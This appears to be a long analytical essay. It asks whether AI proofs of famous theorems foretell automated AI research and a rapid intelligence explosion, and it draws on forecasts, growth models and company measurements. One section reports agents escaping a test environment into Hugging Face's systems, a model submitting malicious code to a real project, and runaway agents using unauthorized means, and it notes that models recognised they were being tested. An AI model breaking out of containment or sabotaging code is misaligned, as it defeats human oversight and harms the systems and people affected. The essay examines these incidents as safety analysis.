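| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Three researchers | The same researchers |

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, built a research system, set it the problem and checked its answer. The system had a complete proof on the third day. It was made for research, but it used a general model.

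A narrow program can still make a discovery, so the skeptics' logical point stands. But AlphaFold no longer fairly represents the systems that worry people. The Riemann proof is itself a piece of software, and the models that write such proofs also write programs and carry out long tasks as agents. Anyone with an account can watch these models code and use tools, so nobody needs a discovery to learn that they can. A proof adds information about how hard a problem the model can solve, rather than how many kinds of problem it can handle.

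### Where the ability thins out

The research group Epoch AI tested the second of these directly. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, 2026, Epoch's staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the answers by hand against what they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

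Two Claude models analyzed a data center at a contractor's level, but the failures in the research tasks are more informative. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Within a week of those results, three computer scientists credited Astra with the ideas that solved the spanning-tree problem. A person who could do that would almost certainly be a competent junior analyst. In mathematics, someone has already decided that the question matters, and a proof checker can reject a bad first attempt. In Epoch's tasks, the model had to judge which questions mattered and reject its own bad attempts, and it did both poorly.

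An employer's standard is demanding, and a model that reaches 82 percent of it may still save people a lot of work. The graders also judged the work by their own organization's style of research, which might differ from a machine learning team's. These models could therefore still be useful for AI research, but the test does show that proving a famous theorem is a poor guide to how well a model can run a project.

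The discoveries are concentrated in the same way. OpenAI's 372 groups are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One explanation is that models are strongest where a computer can mark the answers, because training works best there. Another is that discoveries in other fields take longer to confirm. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that the head of Physical Superintelligence made the second point to TechCrunch, saying that physics needs experiments. If slow confirmation were the only cause, the concentration would be little evidence about the models' ability. But Epoch's staff could grade the work without waiting for any laboratory and still found it inadequate, which favors the first explanation.

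It's also unclear how much of the new mathematics forms new concepts as well as settling questions. Marcus, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, saw no evidence in August that Astra could build theory. The October release provided some evidence, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Moshkovitz, who has worked toward that proof for much of her career. She found the paper horribly written, and said it contained a "completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones specialists had been using.

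Jonathan Keating of Oxford saw mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought people might have lacked the courage, the foresight or the mental capacity to put them together. He told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different at first glance. These are first impressions of arguments that nobody yet fully understands. They are enough to reject the idea that the models only copy, but they don't show that the models invent as Einstein did.

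### Agents outside their instructions

The skeptical reply's point about danger, that the narrow systems it cites never did anything their users hadn't set them to do, doesn't hold for general models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their enclosed environment and into Hugging Face's systems, according to ETV Bharat. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

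Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii”* (2026) reports researchers' view that training on hard mathematics can teach a model to persevere, which would help it in other fields too. It also warns that perseverance is risky, because runaway agents have used illegal or unauthorized means to reach their goals. Barnett and Gillen similarly argue that a system good at getting around obstacles will treat a safeguard as another obstacle.

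The incidents don't establish that skill at discovery causes misconduct. Agents that act on the internet have far more chances to misbehave than a model writing a proof, so their greater access could explain why the incidents involved them. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, not an attempt at discovery. And if skill at discovery caused the misconduct, newer models should misbehave more, but the UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenario. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their good behavior weaker evidence.

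A fairer test would take two copies of one model, train only one of them further on hard proofs, and compare whether each tries to get around the same restriction. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the reasonable view is that discovery and misconduct occur in the same models because both draw on general skill at long tasks. The incidents are already reason to watch such a model closely, and the fact that it proved a theorem adds little.

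### Whose predictions came true

On timing, nearly everyone was wrong except the people who expected rapid progress. About five weeks before the Riemann proof, Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that the problem would not be solved by the end of 2026; thezvi's account reports all three. Superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, had put the chance of another Millennium Prize solution by the end of the year at 10 percent, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. That forecast alone would prove little, since things with a 10 percent chance do happen, but so many misses in the same direction are harder to excuse.

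In December 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already, because the news was coming. When it came, he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company's stock of partly enriched uranium, which isn't deadly yet but may be enriched further by the same process. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including improving AI.

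The one real strength of his warning is that he and others named the sign in advance, so nobody can accuse them of picking out a scary result afterwards. But the sign could still be a poor one, because many people chose this problem on the assumption that anything able to solve it would be formidable at nearly everything. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. That was a thought experiment, not a forecast, but the actual proof came from ordinary computers, with a mathematician choosing the direction.

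The skeptics therefore have the stronger argument about breadth. They said that a machine could solve famous problems without being able to do everything else, and the models that write these proofs still can't reliably do an Epoch employee's job. Epoch published its results three days before Alpöge's announcement, so this doesn't look like an excuse made up afterward. In terms of the earlier calculation, a famous proof is a weaker indicator than people had thought, because a system can produce one while lacking many of the abilities research requires.

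The skeptics were wrong to expect that the weakness would show up first in mathematics, as a shortage of discoveries. That shortage ended within months, and the models turned out to be weak at choosing questions and judging their own work. How much this matters for premise 2 depends on how much of AI research resembles the spanning-tree problem, which has a clear goal and a quick test, and how much resembles day-to-day work at Epoch.

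## From scientific discovery to automated AI research

Some of the work of building AI systems has a clear goal and a quick test, as the spanning-tree problem does. For the rest, nobody can say beforehand what a good answer would look like, and skill at proving theorems is much weaker evidence that a model can do this work.

### What AI researchers do

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, sort the work by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. In July 2025, when the group held the workshop behind its report, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. Engineering is also the part that most resembles proving a theorem:

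| Task | Is there a fixed goal? | How do people check the result? | Like proving a theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and making it faster | Usually | Tests and a stopwatch, often within minutes | Very |
| Debugging | Yes, to make the system work | By running it again, which is cheap for a small program and expensive for a large training run | Partly |
| Running experiments | Yes, once someone has designed them | A crash is obvious, but a subtle mistake can look like a finding | Partly |
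| Coming up with ideas | Only loosely | By experiment, over hours to months | A little |
| Choosing what to pursue | No | Months later, and never for the ideas nobody tried | Hardly |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a coding test that the company runs on each model it releases. The model is given a program that trains a small AI system and is asked to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program must have been very inefficient for such a large speedup to be possible. By comparison, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that Google's experts had already tuned by only 23 percent.

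AI systems have had mixed results at debugging. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. People would normally have needed two or three days. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

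One possible reason for the difference is that an engineer can see at once when the crashes stop, but many mistakes in AI research don't cause a crash. The model still trains but performs slightly worse than it should have, and nobody knows how well it should have performed.

### When a small test gives the wrong answer

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so researchers try most ideas on small models first. This gives an AI agent a score to improve that takes little compute to measure, but the method that works best on small models may not work best on large ones.

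Suppose, using invented numbers, that method A has an error of 4 / C^0.10 and method B has an error of 5 / C^0.12, where C is the amount of computing power. At C = 1,000, A's error is 2.00 and B's is 2.18, so A looks better. At C = 1 billion, A's error is 0.50 and B's is 0.42. B's error is lower once C exceeds about 70,000, but an agent that tests only at C = 1,000 would discard B before reaching that point.

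A careful researcher would test at several sizes. Between C = 10 and C = 1,000, A's error falls by 37 percent and B's by 42 percent, which suggests that B's error will eventually be lower. Chan and Winter's group notes that such extrapolation already works from very small scales in some cases. Extrapolation can't help with a method that exploits a quirk of small models, because the quirk may vanish as the models grow.

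In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent with about $18,000 of computing power and 800 hours of combined work, about ten times what two people work in a week. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

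However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents carried out most stages of a research project, so this is better evidence for premise 2 than any theorem. But the project still had a fixed score, and a high score turned out to be less meaningful than it seemed.

### Judging what to try

Decisions about what to pursue are hard to score because nobody finds out what the rejected options would have led to. Anthropic tried to get around this by reviewing its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step was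 better than the researcher's.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. With 129 cases, each figure could also be off by eight or nine points by chance. The judge was a Claude model, which matters because Epoch AI's staff found that models prefer their own work to better work by people. The improvement between models is more informative than either score because every model faced the same moments.

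Another approach is to have AI systems predict which of two research ideas will work before anyone tries them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which idea would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. This is part of research judgment, but someone had already come up with both ideas, and a benchmark determined which was better. A researcher deciding what to do next year has no short list of ideas to choose from and no benchmark to compare them.

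Anthropic answers that this kind of judgment may matter less than people think. Ideas that change the field, such as the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at much of that. If this is right, AI could take over most of the work without having good judgment. But even routine work takes some judgment, because researchers have to choose which of many possible fixes are worth an expensive test.

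### How much of the work AI already does

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers a case where other work, such as planning, strictly limits how much code engineers can use. If they used to spend half their time on that other work, instantaneous coding could at most double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means that something else changed too. AI may have sped up the other work, or people may now write code that wasn't worth writing before. An earlier Anthropic staff survey gives some support to the second explanation, since 27 percent of the work done with Claude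 consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

The share of code also leaves out most of what research scientists do. Anthropic's broader measure uses an automation scale from Epoch AI, which grades tasks by how much of the work AI does. The best-known figure is the share of work that AI "leads". According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AI leads a task if it completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. By this measure, Claude led 1 percent of Anthropic's R&D work in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

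Other people have described the 26 percent as work that Claude completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. That description is generous, because a person who corrects a project's course may be making its most important decisions. Even so, the figure rose very quickly, from 1 to 26 percent in five months.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. Agent time doesn't measure research output, because an agent can run for hours without accomplishing anything.

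OpenAI's other figures show how much the agents still depended on people. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share could understate their role in planning, since an important decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Three days later, the company's Chris Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

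The figures from both companies fit the table of tasks fairly well. AI has taken over most of the coding and much of the debugging and experiments, while people still make most of the choices. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some experts expected AI to automate nearly everything eventually, and others expected progress to level off much earlier. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so more data of this kind may not settle the disagreement.

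### Which would come first?

Discoveries in other sciences would give little warning of automated AI research if AI learns to do AI research first. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to come first. It is mostly digital, and many of its results can be scored clearly. A company that automates it gains a large advantage over competitors, and AI companies have more data about their own work than about anyone else's. In biology, by contrast, an AI system may have to wait for slow, noisy and expensive experiments.

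Recent events partly support this objection. METR's estimates show Anthropic's models improving faster from October 2025. Claude was writing most of the company's code by May 2026 and leading a quarter of its R&D work by August. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's enzyme finding both came in September, so anyone waiting for a striking discovery would have missed most of these changes. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that factors other than AI likely played a larger role in the acceleration in late 2025.

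The order is different for full automation. Models have proved several famous theorems, but people still direct AI research. This makes sense because checking a proof is even quicker and more reliable than most tests in AI research, and doesn't require training a large model for three months. A famous proof can therefore be an early sign of fully automated AI research, while an autonomous discovery in biology is more likely to be a late one. The objection is a strong reason not to treat all scientific discoveries as the same warning, but it doesn't apply well to mathematics.

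### Measuring AI research directly

People inside an AI company can watch a model try to do AI research, so they don't have to guess its ability from the theorems it proves. Once they know how well it does, learning that it has also proved a theorem should hardly change their estimate.

Outsiders have less evidence because companies can withhold it, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's autumn assessment. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Discoveries are a less direct sign than the companies' own measurements, but the public can see them, and anyone can check a published proof in Lean.

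Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Each can fail in its own way:

| Indicator | What it detects | How early | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Whether a model could do the work | Before companies rely on the model | A model may pass without making real projects faster |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | The real effect on researchers' work | While people still do much of it | The models may be out of date when the trial ends |
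| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have handed over | As it happens | People may fill the time they save with less useful work |
| Staff numbers, and the share of spending that goes to computing power | AI replacing researchers | Late | Companies also hire people and buy chips for other reasons |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People giving up the important choices | Fairly late | A person may approve every decision without examining it |
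| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Harm from automation itself | Only after an attempt | A low count may only mean that nobody noticed |

The group recommends using the indicators together. For example, if AI were making more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Bodkin and colleagues object that the measurements mostly lag behind automation, and that nobody has said which values should make a company stop. The timing objection is weaker for tests of ability, which a company can run before it hands any work to AI.

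The best-known test of this kind measures task length. Researchers time how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then find the length at which a model succeeds at a fixed rate, often 50 percent. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 12 hours a year after that. The length has recently doubled about every four months, or three times a year. At that rate, 12 hours in early 2026 would become 96 hours, more than two working weeks, in early 2027.

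This trend can give years of warning, unlike a single discovery. But a project is a long series of tasks. If a model succeeds at each task half the time, and nobody corrects its failures, it gets through ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 percent, it succeeds about once in nine. The tasks also need to be long enough to be difficult. METR found that Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, so it doesn't cover models that companies haven't released.

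A sudden change in such a trend is harder to interpret than the trend itself. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them, including task length. The cause seemed to be the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, rather than AI doing AI research. Someone who took the faster progress as a sign of automated research could have raised a false alarm.

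METR therefore tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the increase came from AI. It put the pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. This method measures the acceleration people are worried about, but only after it has begun. The estimate of the pace is also imprecise. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so the estimate may exaggerate the real improvement.

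Outsiders would have seen the change even later. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. This is quick and can pick up changes within weeks, but the answers are hard to trust. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI tools, the median answers were three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. At Anthropic, the median answer in March 2026 was about four times the output. By October, users of its most capable internal model reported about 12 times the productivity in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR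 treated those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Even an accurate answer would be hard to convert into a pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up researchers' labor fivefold would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. If that gain was fourfold, doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times. A twelvefold gain would be well above the threshold for doubling by Redwood's guess, but far below it by Anthropic's estimate.

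### Checking whether people still understand the work

None of these measurements shows whether the people in charge of AI research understand what the AI has done. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this with comprehension audits, which resemble a doctoral oral exam. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible then have to explain it without help from AI.

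The auditors expect the team to understand thoroughly how the work is designed, what the code does and how the work was carried out, and to be familiar with the main findings and analysis. They don't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody can fully explain that yet. If the team fails, it must stop developing the work and hold back any release that depends on it until the team can explain it. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, which can include withdrawing earlier releases.

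An audit could give an early warning about premise 4, the claim that progress will outrun oversight. People can lose track of AI's work because there is too much of it, long before any of it is too difficult for them. There are signs this has started. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomized experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well than those who didn't, and on average weren't significantly faster.

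Audits can mislead in both directions. A team may fail because it was careless with a fairly weak model, which is weak evidence about whether AI can do research alone. Another team may pass because it studied after the auditor scheduled the meeting, and the auditor sees only a sample of the work. A company could also pass every audit while its models improved twice as fast as before, and understanding each change wouldn't give people more time to prepare for the next one.

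## From automated AI research to rapid takeoff

How much time people would have to prepare for each change depends on how much automated research would speed up AI progress.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) quotes I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The claim is too strong, because an explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink or slow down too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/4, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2.

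### The feedback loop in numbers

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published a modern version of the argument. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems.

Automated systems could do the work of millions of researchers, while leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power could produce about 20 million workdays of research every day. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power as today's.

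A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Let A be the level of software, measured by how far it makes a given amount of computing power go, and let L be the amount of research labor. Then

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where dA/dt is the rate at which software improves and c is a constant. λ measures how much it helps to add researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A and dividing by A gives the pace of progress, meaning the proportional growth rate of A:

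pace ∝ A^(λ − β) = A^(λ(1 − 1/r)), with r = λ/β

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

The table shows what happens when λ = 1 and training efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year. That is roughly the recent rate, a doubling about every 4.5 months.

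| r | Pace once A has grown 1,000-fold | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About a twentieth of the starting pace | 24 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 3.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 26 times | 1.1 years |

At r = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so progress speeds up by the cube root of 1,000, or tenfold. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues use slightly different values and also get a tenfold speedup after about a year and a half.

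The start could be faster than the table shows, because the table leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. It also leaves out every limit except the difficulty of finding ideas. At r = 1.5, the equation makes A infinite two months after the pace reaches tenfold, so it must stop being true at some point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the remaining room for efficiency gains at between 6 and 16 factors of ten. A 1,000-fold gain is three factors of ten, so by that estimate software could improve 1,000-fold before reaching the limits on efficiency.

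### How well anyone knows r

Chan's group relies on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate, but the uncertainty is large. Ho and Whitfill think there is a 90 percent chance that r is between 1.07 and 3.21 for language models. For the other two fields, the ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

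Ho and Whitfill are critical of these numbers. They used published papers to estimate how much research went into each field, but fields borrow from one another. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision work behind residual connections, a design feature of language models that drew heavily on that field. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power, and their inputs give an r just under 1.

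A deeper problem with estimating r from the past is that computing power grew very quickly in the years these estimates cover, and some software improvements help only in large training runs. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore have come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower in a future where research labor grows enormously and the supply of chips doesn't. Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and one brilliant AI researcher might accomplish more than any number of mediocre ones.

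### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending at AI companies goes to computing power and one third to people. In the simplest model of how the two combine, these shares mean that doubling the researchers without adding chips gives only a third as much benefit, measured in doublings, as doubling both. That divides every estimate of r by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

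Whether that model is right depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. A good researcher might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in chips per employee when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is above 1, labor can replace computing power well enough for a software-driven explosion to be possible, but if it is below 1, a shortage of chips will almost certainly stop it.

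Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58. Their second, which allowed for experiments getting bigger as the leading models get bigger, gave −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the model. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. If that ratio changed much over time, both results could be wrong.

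History somewhat supports the second model. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and researchers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. However, AI systems might get better at using small models to predict results for large ones.

A shortage of chips could also allow a large speedup before halting it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula that economists often apply to complementary inputs. With an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83 and equal weight on labor and chips, unlimited labor raises research output by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. A year of progress would then take less than two weeks. At an elasticity of zero, unlimited labor wouldn't help at all. Most of the disagreement about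 takeoff lies between those two values, and the famous proofs of 2026 can't narrow it down, because checking a proof doesn't require training a model.

People on both sides of the debate take this friction seriously. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, says that automating research effort alone won't "drive this enormous capabilities progress". Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, calls limited computing power the strongest objection to a software explosion. Erdil also said in 2025 that AI was very far from doing fairly simple software engineering on its own. That is no longer true, but the point about computing power doesn't depend on it.

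### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI companies have trained their models mostly on text from the internet, and the supply of new text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check which ones succeeded. AI research provides much of the same kind of feedback.

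The shortage could be more serious elsewhere. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will need real-world data, which takes time to collect. A model that reasons perfectly can still fail if it is wrong about how a factory or a cell works. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving itself on coding and mathematics tests while improving much more slowly at everything else.

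Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and the work left to people would limit the overall speed. Even if AI does its part instantly, research goes only 20 times as fast when AI does 95 percent of the work, and 100 times as fast when it does 99 percent, so the speedup depends heavily on the last few tasks. Toner and colleagues describe another possibility, adapted from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, in which research could go very fast with people still at the center of it, because progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

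Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Chan's group cites theoretical work showing that automation can keep such tasks from holding back progress if the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks fast enough, in hardware research as well as software. That work shows an explosion is possible in principle, but not that the share will shrink that fast.

Training runs also slow the feedback loop, because the leading ones can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one cycle of the loop the "generation time" and shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls toward zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. He finds it plausible that the generation time would reach a minimum while each cycle still improved AI by a fixed proportion. In that case, progress might speed up as AI replaces people, settle at a much faster steady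 rate, and then level off.

A minimum generation time rules out the infinities in the equations but still allows very fast progress. If ability doubles with each three-month generation, it grows 16-fold in a year. If each generation instead squares the previous level, a level of 2 becomes 65,536 in the same year. Companies can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training run without waiting three months each time, though how far that can go is unknown.

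### Is the loop strong enough now?

The calculations so far assume full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's partly automated research could already sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. They measure ability with Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which a doubling of software efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. They put the overall return on research spending at about 1, so those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research output, which they calculate as a gain of 15 percent per point.

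Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported for a model of similar date, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The threshold is 15 percent a point, which would have required a nine- or tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

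The result is reassuring only about the recent past. The value of a point seems to be rising, because each new model takes over work that earlier ones couldn't do at all. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's tentative finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic does not show that the feedback loop is strong enough to keep going alone. Some gains are also one-off. If a program already runs at half the speed its chip allows, AI can at most double that speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and further progress then depends on the rest.

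If software improvements alone can't keep the feedback loop going, money could, because better models bring in more revenue that a company can spend on chips. This route is slower because data centers take years to build, and it also depends on politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### A fast laboratory in a slow world

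Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also doubt that progress inside AI companies would change the world quickly. Organizations take years to rearrange their work around a new tool, and laws and habits take longer to change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that supports this view. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

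This is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic growth, but a weaker reason to doubt premise 3, because AI companies adopt their own tools quickly and the feedback loop doesn't need other customers. Some dangers also don't depend on widespread adoption. An attacker can use a new hacking ability against a hospital that has never bought an AI system.

Slow adoption might even hide the danger. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected a delay between automated AI research and large effects elsewhere, because AI systems would have to learn each new field by trial and error. Governments could use that time to respond. But participants also considered a case where AI research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company that built them.

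### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of takeoff differ widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. That would be full automation, which might not bring a rapid takeoff.

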